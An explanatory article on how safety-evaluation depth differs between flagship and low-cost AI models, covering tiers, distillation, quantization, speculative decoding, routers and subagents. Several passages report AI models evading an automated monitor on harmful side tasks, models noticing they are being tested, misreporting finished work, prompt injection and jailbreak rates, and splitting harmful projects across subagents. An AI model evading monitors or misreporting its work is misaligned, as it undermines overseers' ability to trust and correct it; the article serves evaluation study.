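# Safety testing of cheap and flagship AI models: how its depth varies by model size and deployment tier

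## Model tiers and the parts of a safety evaluation

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually sell them in families. The models in a family share a name or generation but differ in size, speed and price. The flagship is the most capable model available in the family at a given time. Smaller, faster models do much of the high-volume work, such as sorting messages or summarising documents. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. It reports the tests and the protections around the model in a system card, which some developers call a model card. Cheap models do not always receive the same tests as the flagship, and how far the flagship's results can substitute for the missing tests is disputed.

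The Claude models, made by the US company Anthropic, are a typical range. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of text that is on average a little shorter than a word. The prices below are from its *Pricing* page in mid-November 2026.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | Demanding reasoning, long autonomous tasks |
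| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | Long-running coding and knowledge work |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | A balance of speed and intelligence |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | Classification, extraction, routing |

The Haiku 5.5 prices apply to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and rise fivefold above that. For prompts within that limit, Opus 5.5 costs forty times as much per token as Haiku 5.5. Capability does not fall in proportion to price. Anthropic (2026) reports scores of 167.93 for Sonnet 5.5 and 169.12 for Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much, on an index that combines many capability tests. Haiku 5.5 scored well below both.

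### Tiers by size, reasoning effort and access

A tier is a level at which a developer offers a model. The most familiar tiers are based on size. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a capable lower-cost option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts (the number of learned values in a model), so outsiders infer size from price, speed and position in the product range. Developers can make models cheaper through distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision.

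A model's place in the range can change within months. Sol was the flagship in July 2026. By November OpenAI had put a more expensive model, Astra, above it, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described Sol as OpenAI's model for everyday work. The cheapest models can also be older versions. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list of late November shows GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2, while the small models were still GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10, according to the rates on OpenAI's help pages. Comparing "the flagship" with "the small model" may therefore mean comparing releases, and safety tests, from different months.

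Reasoning effort is a setting for how many tokens a model spends thinking before it answers. Chat products often offer it as named modes. An instant mode replies immediately, while a thinking mode works through the problem first. A parallel mode, often labeled "Pro", runs several lines of reasoning at once and draws one answer from them. These labels are unreliable. In Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), a vendor's guide, "GPT-6 Pro" is ChatGPT's name for the Astra model.

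A model's effort level can affect what a user pays almost as much as its size does. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, the software developer Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle at each of its five effort levels. The drawing took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents at the lowest level. At the highest, it took 5 minutes 9 seconds and cost 3.4 cents, about 36 times as much. That is close to the forty-fold difference in price per token between Haiku and Opus.

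The last basis for tiers is access, meaning who may use a model and with which safeguards. Free and paying customers may be offered different models. When OpenAI cut its GPT-5.6 prices in July, it gave Terra to free users of its work assistant and coding tool and let most paying subscribers choose between Terra and Luna, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. Software developers reach the same models through a programming interface (API) and write their own instructions, without the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company adds in its own chat product. The same model can behave very differently in the two settings. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view on political questions 41.4% of the time through the API and 60.2% of the time on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt includes an instruction to engage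 with different viewpoints.

Some access tiers are limited to vetted users. OpenAI sells a cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, and a life-sciences model, GPT-6 Rosalind, only through trusted-access programmes. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone but limited its sibling, Mythos 5, to a small number of trusted partners, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card. Cheap models can also have a tier for vetted users. Security professionals can apply for looser restrictions on Haiku 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Some access tiers are temporary. OpenAI first showed all three GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the request of the US government, according to an announcement that Willison quotes.

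### What a pre-release evaluation contains

A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do at a task such as finding software vulnerabilities. Refusals would hide the ability, so testers try to remove them. Anthropic switched off Haiku 5.5's cyber safeguards before measuring the model's offensive skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes a test of simulated influence campaigns that used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Removing refusals is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning. The developer's own risk teams do most of this testing, with biologists or security specialists where the subject requires them.

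A success in such a test proves that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that these testers, with these tools, did not get it to. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) warns that its manipulation tests may not draw out the model's full ability.

Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's levels are High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate batches of biological tests for each. Google's equivalent is the critical capability level, which has a lower alert threshold as an early warning. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 covers novel weapons. Models in the same family can fall on different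 sides of a threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both Astra and Sol meet the Critical level for cybersecurity but only Astra meets the High level for AI self-improvement.

A behaviour evaluation tests what a model tends to do, such as refusing harmful requests or staying within its instructions. The result is a rate that holds for the conditions of the test. Staff with policy expertise typically write the scenarios, while other AI models play the user and grade the replies. For one test of Haiku 5.5 as a coding agent, Anthropic wrote 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but legitimate ones, so that a model could not score well by refusing everything. It ran each request ten times. OpenAI also takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write its own final reply to each, and counts how many of these replies break its content rules.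 For GPT-5.6, it ran this simulation only on Sol.

Capability tests remove a model's reluctance to attempt a task, which behaviour tests have to preserve. Some results mix capability with behaviour. Anthropic tested whether its models could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching them. On one version of the test, with the models' reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Part of the gap arose because Haiku often declined to try, so the 6% is a poor measure of what it could do if someone trained that reluctance out of it.

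Safeguards are the protections around a model, such as classifiers that block harmful answers, account monitoring and restricted access. Testers evaluate them by attacking the product in the form customers use. OpenAI runs its disallowed content tests on the model without safeguards. It tests the safeguards separately, using human experts, outside testers and an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat safeguards across many different requests. The results of these attacks apply only to the combination of model and safeguards tested, and do not carry over to a cheaper model with lighter safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5's cyber safeguards permit a wider range of defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's.

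In human red-teaming, people try to make the model fail in ways that no prepared test set anticipates. Google DeepMind assigns this to specialist teams outside the group that built the model, and they also look for problems that the company's written policies don't cover. Red-teamers are good at finding failures and how someone would trigger them, but they seldom make enough attempts to estimate how common each failure is.

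Outside testers add some independence to a safety evaluation because they have less reason than the developer to want the model to pass. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a private evaluation group. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic used it on Haiku 5.5. The developer still decides how long outside testers have and which version of the model they see.

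### What makes one evaluation deeper than another

Evaluation depth means how many risks a developer tests for, how hard the testers try, how many samples they take, and whether outsiders take part. The table breaks it into items to check when comparing two models.

| Component | Shallower | Deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | One or two, or content rules only | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
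| Elicitation | Default prompts on the release model | Refusals removed, tools supplied, fine-tuning, expert guidance |
| Samples | One run per question | Many runs of many tasks, with error margins |
| Reasoning effort | A single setting, or none stated | Every setting on sale, including the highest |
| Outside access | None | Independent testers with early access and few restrictions |
| Publication | A verdict | Methods, scores, failures and the exact version tested |

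A model's tier can directly influence these choices. Anthropic used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities, without the human experts and participants it uses for stronger models, because Haiku was "not at the frontier". A related problem arises if a developer tests a cheap model at its default reasoning effort but sells it with a higher setting, because customers can then use abilities that no one tested. OpenAI addressed this in the GPT-5.6 card by plotting performance as a curve across effort levels.

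The rarer a failure is, the more trials a test needs to detect it. If a model passes all n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in Anthropic's election test, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1% on requests of that kind. Estimates of low success rates are similarly imprecise. In a test on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the model ran code of its choice in 4 of 410 attempts. That is about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.5%, or wider if many of the attempts repeated the same few flaws.

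The number of attempts also changes the attack success rate. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. On a benchmark of prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or email for the model to obey), attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, that would be about 0.5% per attempt. A developer could truthfully report either number, so the rates in two cards are comparable only when they allow the same number of attempts.

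### Published depth and actual depth

A system card can omit some of the testing a developer did. Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5, its small model of October 2025, in scenarios designed to provoke blackmail, attempted murder and the framing of someone for financial crimes, but withheld the full results. In a passage of the card quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that the model's output often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests, and that it did not trust the model's behaviour there to represent real situations. Google DeepMind lists results for "some" of its internal safety evaluations of Gemini 3.7 Flash and puts its full frontier-safety report in a separate document. Developers also update cards after release. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July and added results from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, on 3 August.

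When a card has no entry for a test, the developer may have skipped the test, run it without publishing the result, or reported it elsewhere, and an outsider usually cannot tell which. A published figure can also describe a slightly different version of the model from the one released. For example, Haiku 5.5's score on multi-stage cyber operations, 3.3% of challenges completed, came from a pre-release version.

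The length of a system card is a poor guide to the rigour of the testing. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called Anthropic's cards "giant doorstops" and found OpenAI's shorter card stingy, which is a fair complaint about how much the public learns. But length also depends on how a company organises its cards. Google's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash is short partly because it refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card for the training data, safety policies and evaluation approach, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card covers three models at once. The space given to a topic doesn't reliably reflect the effort spent on it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has some 27 pages on monitorability (whether an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions) and about four on jailbreaks and prompt injection together, yet the summary of the GPT-5.6 card covers more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated jailbreak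 search in one sentence. Section headings don't show the depth of testing either. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* has sections on safeguards, agentic safety, alignment and catastrophic risk, much as the company's flagship cards do, but a section on biological weapons can rest on a few automated tests or on months of work with human experts.

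## How low-cost, high-throughput models are built and served

Between July and September 2026, the input price of OpenAI's Luna tier fell from $1 to $0.10 per million tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna launched at $1, according to an announcement that Willison quotes, and OpenAI cut its price by 80% on 30 July. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna then launched at half the reduced price, and that OpenAI credited better inference (running a finished model) and caching. A developer can cut costs by building a cheaper model or by serving an existing one more efficiently. Earlier safety results are more likely to still apply after a change in serving than after a switch to a cheaper model.

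A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. Together, these probabilities determine how likely each possible answer is for a given prompt, which is called the output distribution. A behaviour test estimates how often a behaviour occurs under that distribution. If a cost-saving method preserves the distribution, earlier test results still hold for the same prompts and settings. Otherwise, those results describe a different system, and the new one may or may not behave the same way.

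| Method | Effect on the output distribution |
|---|---|
| Training a small model on more data | New model with its own distribution |
| Distillation | New model that approximates the larger one |
| Pruning, quantization | Altered version of the original |
| Mixture of experts | Part of the model's design, so tests of the finished model cover it |
| Batching, prompt caching | Preserved, apart from rounding |
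| Exact speculative decoding | Preserved, apart from rounding |
| Reasoning effort | Altered, with the same weights |
| Routing, fallback, subagents | Another model produces some or all of the output |

Small changes to a model's token probabilities add up over a long answer. Suppose a method moves 0.1% of the probability from some tokens to others at each step. Over 500 tokens, the original and altered models could produce different answers up to 39% of the time (1 − 0.999^500), even with their random draws matched as closely as possible. Most of those differences would be harmless rewording, but a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers could become several times more common without visibly changing the score on a general benchmark.

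### Training on more data and distillation

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 × N. The computation needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens could instead train a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion. The smaller model would usually be less capable, but it would need a tenth of the computation to generate each token. For a model that handles billions of requests, that saving soon exceeds any extra computation used in training.

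A model trained this way has its own weights (parameters), so a flagship's test results don't automatically apply to it. Giving both models the same safety training makes similar behaviour likely, but the smaller one may still fail to recognise a harmful request disguised in an unfamiliar way.

In distillation, engineers call the larger model the teacher and the smaller one the student. In ordinary training a model learns to predict the token that came next in a text. A distilled model also learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the possible next tokens. The standard loss, which is the quantity that training tries to minimise, is:

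L = α · CE(y, s₁) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(t_T ‖ s_T)

Here y is the correct token, s₁ is the student's ordinary set of probabilities, and t_T and s_T are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T. The cross-entropy term, CE, penalises the student for giving the correct token a low probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The temperature enters when a model turns its raw scores z into probabilities:

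p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. If the teacher gives three tokens raw scores of 5, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6% at T = 1, but 57%, 27% and 16% at T = 4. The student then learns more about how the teacher ranks unlikely tokens. The factor T² offsets the weaker training signal at high temperatures. A simpler kind of distillation trains the student on answers the teacher has written, which works even when the teacher is available only through an API.

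A distilled model's outputs differ from its teacher's because the student has too few parameters to match the teacher on every prompt. It matches best on prompts like those in its training set. If those are mostly code and customer-service questions, the set will contain few examples of how the teacher responds to a request for help with a nerve agent. A developer has to test the student itself to find out whether it refuses the requests the teacher refuses.

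### Pruning and quantization

Pruning removes parts of a trained model. A developer can set individual weights to zero, usually those whose removal changes the output least on sample text, or remove whole layers. Removing layers speeds up the model more reliably, since many chips gain little from scattered zeros. The developer then usually trains the pruned model briefly, often by distillation from the original, to recover lost ability. Pruning changes the output distribution, and the choice of sample text can affect which behaviours suffer. Weights that matter mainly for refusing dangerous requests will look dispensable if the sample contains no such requests.

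Quantization, unlike pruning, keeps all the weights. It replaces each weight w with a small integer q, and a group of weights shares one scale s:

q = round(w / s), limited to the allowed range

restored weight = s × q

A common 4-bit scheme uses the integers from −7 to 7 and sets s to the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 7. If the largest weight is 0.70, s is 0.10. A weight of 0.26 then becomes 3, which represents 0.30. The error is at most half of s. Some schemes add an offset for groups of weights that aren't centred on zero.

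Storing weights in fewer bits saves a lot of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds about 1.1 GB. The 16-bit version needs at least two accelerators (specialised AI chips) with 80 GB of memory each, while the 4-bit version fits on one with room left for users' conversations. The 4-bit version also runs faster, because an accelerator generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

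Rounding moves most of the weights slightly, so quantization also changes the output distribution. The change rarely matters when the model strongly prefers one token, but it can reverse the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. The requests most at risk are therefore those the model only narrowly refuses. Developers can reduce the loss of quality by training the model with the rounding already in place, but this produces another set of weights. The simplest precaution is to run the safety tests on the quantized version that customers will use. That isn't fully possible for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can quantize it after release.

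### Mixture of experts

An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and a small gating network chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in February 2026, has 397 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Its computation per token is close to that of an ordinary 17-billion-parameter model. The provider still has to keep all 397 billion parameters in memory, which takes about 794 GB at 16 bits, so the design is most economical when many users share the hardware. The design also makes the term "small model" ambiguous, since a model can be cheap to run and still contain a great deal of knowledge.

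The developer chooses this design before training, so tests of the finished model already reflect it. Those tests would stop applying only if a provider later removed experts or activated fewer of them, which amounts to pruning.

### What developers disclose about their small models

Google discloses which model a cheaper one is based on, but seldom how it made the cheaper one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) describes the model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture and training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes its successor as "based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite". Neither Flash-Lite card mentions distillation, pruning, parameter count or numerical precision. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 was more specific, disclosing that Google had used distillation for models of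 Flash size and smaller.

A model described as "based on" another can differ greatly from it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, while the model it is based on scored 38.3%. Google almost certainly trained Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite further on more recent data, because its knowledge extends to March 2026, the month Google published the older model's card. Its rate of unjustified refusals was also 5.32 percentage points higher, which no test of the older model could have revealed.

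OpenAI discloses less about how its small models relate to its large ones. In the training section of its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI describes the same kind of reinforcement learning for its thinking model and for the mini and nano versions, but does not explain how it made the smaller two. Its announcement of GPT-5.4 mini and nano gives prices, speeds, uses and benchmark scores, but does not explain how OpenAI made the models.

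A smaller model can nearly match a larger one on some tasks and fall far behind on others. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini scored 54.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. On a test of retrieving details from texts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, mini scored 47.7% and the larger model 86.0%. Safety behaviour may be just as uneven. A model that struggles to retrieve details from long texts could follow a restriction in its system prompt at the start of a conversation but fail to follow it 100,000 tokens later. A test made up of short prompts would not detect that failure.

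The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5* covers the model's price, benchmarks and safeguards but not its training method. The one technical clue is Willison's finding that Haiku 5.5 splits the same long prompt into about 1.25 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5 does. A model that splits text differently can't be just a pruned or quantized copy of its predecessor, so Anthropic must have retrained at least part of it. The finding doesn't show whether a larger Claude model served as the teacher.

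Prices are a poor guide to how a small model was made. GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.75 per million input tokens, three times as much as GPT-5 mini did, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.4 mini and nano*. The Luna tier's price fell tenfold because of a new model, cheaper serving and OpenAI's choice of margin, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

### Batching, caching and speculative decoding

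With batching, the accelerator reads the model's weights from memory once and uses them to compute the next token for many users together. As one user's answer ends, the provider adds another request to the batch. Each user's calculation is normally separate, so in exact arithmetic batching leaves the output distribution unchanged. Real hardware rounds at every step, and the order in which it adds numbers can depend on the size of the batch. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. This is one reason the same prompt can produce different answers even when the software always picks the most probable token. These differences have no consistent direction and shouldn't shift a measured refusal rate by much. In some mixture-of-experts systems, users' calculations aren't fully separate, because the system limits how many tokens an expert can process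 per batch, so one user's answer can depend on other users' traffic.

On price lists, "batch" usually means a discount for work that can wait. Anthropic charges half price for batch requests to Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Prompt caching lets a provider avoid processing the same text repeatedly. As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate values for each token that it uses to write the answer. The provider can store these values and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. Willison's *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war* (2026) lists September prices for cached input at a tenth of the normal rate on OpenAI's models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. By November, OpenAI was charging $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol and $0.10 per million cached ones, according to Mynavi News's *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表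 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). At those rates, having an agent read a 50,000-token file 40 times costs about $0.30 with caching instead of $4, excluding any charge for storing the values.

Prompt caching preserves the output distribution because it reuses values that the model would otherwise compute again. Some applications instead store complete answers and return them to later users who ask similar questions. This changes the output, because a user can receive an answer to a question that differs from theirs in an important detail.

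In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model proposes several tokens, and a large target model checks them all in a single pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. OpenAI described the technique in its engineering account of GPT-5.6 as a way to improve speed and efficiency. If the target model assigns a proposed token x probability p(x) and the draft model assigns it q(x), the software accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and samples a replacement token with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

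Suppose the next token will begin either a refusal or a harmful answer, and the target model would refuse 90% of the time but the draft model only 60%. The draft model proposes the harmful token 40% of the time. The software accepts that proposal with probability 0.1/0.4, or one time in four, so 10% of responses begin a harmful answer. In the remaining 30%, the software replaces the harmful token with a refusal. Together with the 60% in which the draft model proposed a refusal, this gives 90%, the same as the target model's rate. The same holds for any number of possible tokens, because the chance of producing token x is min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which equals p(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the target and draft models assign to x.

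A draft model with poor safety training therefore slows the system without making it less safe. If the target accepts each proposed token with probability 0.8 and the draft proposes four at a time, each pass yields about 3.4 tokens on average. The guarantee depends on the exact acceptance rule. A provider can gain more speed by accepting any token to which the target assigns a reasonably high probability, but the draft model then influences the answers. Outsiders can't tell which rule a provider uses unless the provider discloses it.

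Developers also change the code and hardware under a model after testing it. Three weeks after publishing the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI announced that Sol had rewritten some of the low-level code that runs the model, helping to cut serving costs by 20%. OpenAI also built a tool to check such code for numerical correctness. The company offered Sol on hardware from the chip company Cerebras at up to 14 times the standard speed (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). Changes like these, if made faithfully, alter only how the model's calculations are rounded. For a separate Fast mode, OpenAI promised up to 2.5 times the speed "with no change in intelligence". This promise is about capability, and a quantized model could meet it on benchmarks while answering a few borderline requests differently. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the numerical precision of either Fast or standard processing.

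### Reasoning effort, routers and fallback

Changing the reasoning effort changes the text a model produces before its answer, and so the distribution of its answers, even though the weights stay the same. Longer reasoning gives a model more chance to recognise a disguised harmful request, but also more chance to solve a dangerous problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page lists six levels, from none to max, with medium as the default. With GPT-6, software developers can change the level during a task without losing the cached prompt, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026), so a single task can combine several levels at little extra cost. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna for misleading claims about coding work at maximum effort. This is a sensible test of the strongest setting, but customers who buy Luna to save money will often choose a lower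 one, where the rate of misleading claims could be higher or lower.

Parallel modes, which run several lines of reasoning at once, raise a similar issue. OpenAI did not repeat its GPT-5 safety tests in this mode because it considered results from the single-line thinking model "strong proxies". That is plausible for refusals, since each line comes from the same model, but weaker for dangerous capabilities. If one line solves a problem 20% of the time, at least one of eight independent lines will solve it 83% of the time. A mode that reliably picked out the correct solution would be far more capable than the version tested.

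When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent each request to a fast model or a slower thinking model, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Routing doesn't change either model's output distribution, but the user receives a mixture of the two. On the GPT-5 card's jailbreak test for non-violent crime, the thinking model produced unsafe output 0.5% of the time and the fast model 6.6% of the time. If the router assigned such prompts at random, the combined rate would be about 3.6% with half going to each model and 5.4% with 80% going to the fast model.

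An attacker can word a request to look simple in the hope that the router will send it to the weaker model. OpenAI also kept training its router on users' behaviour, such as when they switched models, so the share of requests each model received could change after release even if the models stayed the same. Testing each model separately is necessary, but only a test of the whole product shows which model a harmful request reaches. In the API, the name "gpt-5.6" is an alias that sends requests to Sol, and a company that relies on an alias should check which model it points to before citing a safety result.

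Under fallback, a service switches users to another model when they reach a usage limit. With GPT-5, a mini version of each model handled the remaining requests. GPT-5.4 mini did the same for paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Heavy users are therefore the most likely to get the smaller model, possibly partway through a long conversation that began with the larger one. A test that starts every conversation afresh would miss any problem with the switch. Substitution can also complicate comparisons between models. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, it excluded nine tasks on which Fable had switched to a substitute model, according to Mynavi News.

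### Small models as subagents

Developers increasingly combine models of different sizes in one task. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-5.4 can plan the work and make the final judgement while GPT-5.4 mini subagents search the code or review large files in parallel. OpenAI suggested a similar division for GPT-5.6, with Sol planning and Luna writing the code and running the tests. Anthropic intends Haiku 5.5 to work alongside Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on coding tasks. Meta's Muse Ember, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens, is meant for repetitive work planned by a larger model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

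A system in which a flagship model delegates work to a cheaper subagent behaves differently from either model alone. Even when the user has chosen the flagship, the cheaper model often reads the files and web pages where an attacker could hide instructions. The flagship receives only the subagent's summary, which may omit signs of the attack. A subagent may also receive only one harmless-looking step of a harmful project, and so have no reason to refuse it. Developers can test for both problems by running the complete system, with the same combination of models that customers use, on tasks that contain hidden instructions or have a harmful overall goal.

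## Three views on how deeply a cheap model should be tested

A developer that sells three models, each at six effort levels and with or without tools, has 36 configurations on the market. It can't give each one months of expert testing, so it has to decide which to test in depth and which to judge from other results. There are three views on how to decide, though few people hold any of them in pure form. Some would test the flagship thoroughly and apply its results to the cheaper models. Critics of that approach want separate tests for every release, because a smaller model is a different model with its own failures. Others would set the depth of testing by exposure, meaning how many people use a model, what tools it can operate, who can reach it and what safeguards it has.

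### Testing the flagship on behalf of the family

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) states the flagship-first view most plainly. Flash was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, and Pro had not reached any critical capability level, so Google concluded that "we can rely on results reported for Gemini 3 Pro". Siméon Campos, of the French organisation SaferAI, described similar logic in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on a European code that major AI developers have signed. He gave the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar protections, he explained, it has very little left to do for them, and most of the effort goes into Opus.

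Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Tested at its best, the flagship is below the capability threshold for a given risk.
2. The cheaper model is no more capable than the flagship in that domain.
3. The cheaper model's safeguards are at least as strong as the flagship's.
4. The cheaper model is therefore below the threshold too, and a person who misuses it gets no more help than the flagship would give.

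The first two premises are enough to place the cheaper model below the threshold, because the threshold is defined by ability. The premise about safeguards matters because safeguards affect what a malicious user can obtain in practice. A flagship that could give useful advice but blocks the request may be safer than a weaker model that answers it.

A flagship's test results can clear a cheaper model only if the flagship is below the threshold. If the flagship has crossed it, the cheaper model could be on either side, and the developer must either test that model or treat it as if it had crossed too. thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, quotes OpenAI's statement that all three GPT-5.6 models rated High for biological and cyber risks, the first time its smaller models had received that rating in any category. As more flagships cross thresholds, developers will be able to clear fewer cheap models using the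 flagship's results.

Developers need evidence beyond a lower price that the cheaper model is no more capable than the flagship. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the European code, requires the cheaper model to score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, know of no difference that would materially raise the risk, and allow a safety margin for measurement error. A prudent developer would want the margin to cover mistakes in testing the flagship as well, because if testers failed to draw out its full ability, the error would carry over to every cheaper model assessed using that result.

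The Code also indicates how much work this approach saves. It specifies four risks for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A family of three models would need twelve full assessments if the developer treated each model separately, but only four if the flagship alone were fully assessed. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and it waives independent outside testing for a model that qualifies as similarly safe. Some of these assessments can run in parallel, so the developer saves more labour than calendar time. Biologists and security specialists are scarce, and confirming that a weak model is weak leaves them less time to test the model most likely to be dangerous.

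### Testing every release

Supporters of separate tests can accept that a small model is weaker than the flagship and still object to relying on the flagship's result. A model below a capability threshold can obey instructions hidden in a web page or misreport finished work, and these behavioural failures depend on each model's own training.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists what a safety test must establish before anyone can apply its result beyond the test. The sample must be large enough to detect a difference that matters, the inputs must resemble real use, and passing must reflect a general tendency to behave safely, not just skill at passing that test. These conditions are demanding even for a single model. Extending a flagship's result to a smaller model also requires assuming that the two behave alike on inputs nobody has tried on the smaller one.

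*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Scaffolding is the software around a model that divides up tasks, calls tools and passes the results back. The paper reports that models differed by an order of magnitude in how vulnerable their safety scores were to scaffolding, and it recommends testing a model in every setup that developers intend customers to use. Models from the same family may differ less because their training has more in common, but a developer would have to measure the difference to know.

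Critics have often made this case in response to a particular release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it "is not a frontier model" (statement reproduced in AllSides, 2025). Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told TechCrunch (2025) that the model's improved performance strengthened the case for a safety report. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with the most capable models available, while Woodside focused on how much it had improved.

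Mahajan and Wang (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, objected to a release at the top of the price range. GPT-5.4 Pro went on sale in March 2026 with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. They had noticed the practice after Mahajan accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro scored noticeably higher, and when they looked for published safety results to compare, they found none. After readers pointed out that Pro was probably the Thinking model running in a parallel mode, Mahajan and Wang corrected the post but kept their recommendations, because the complete system is more capable than the model alone in areas that bear on catastrophic risk.

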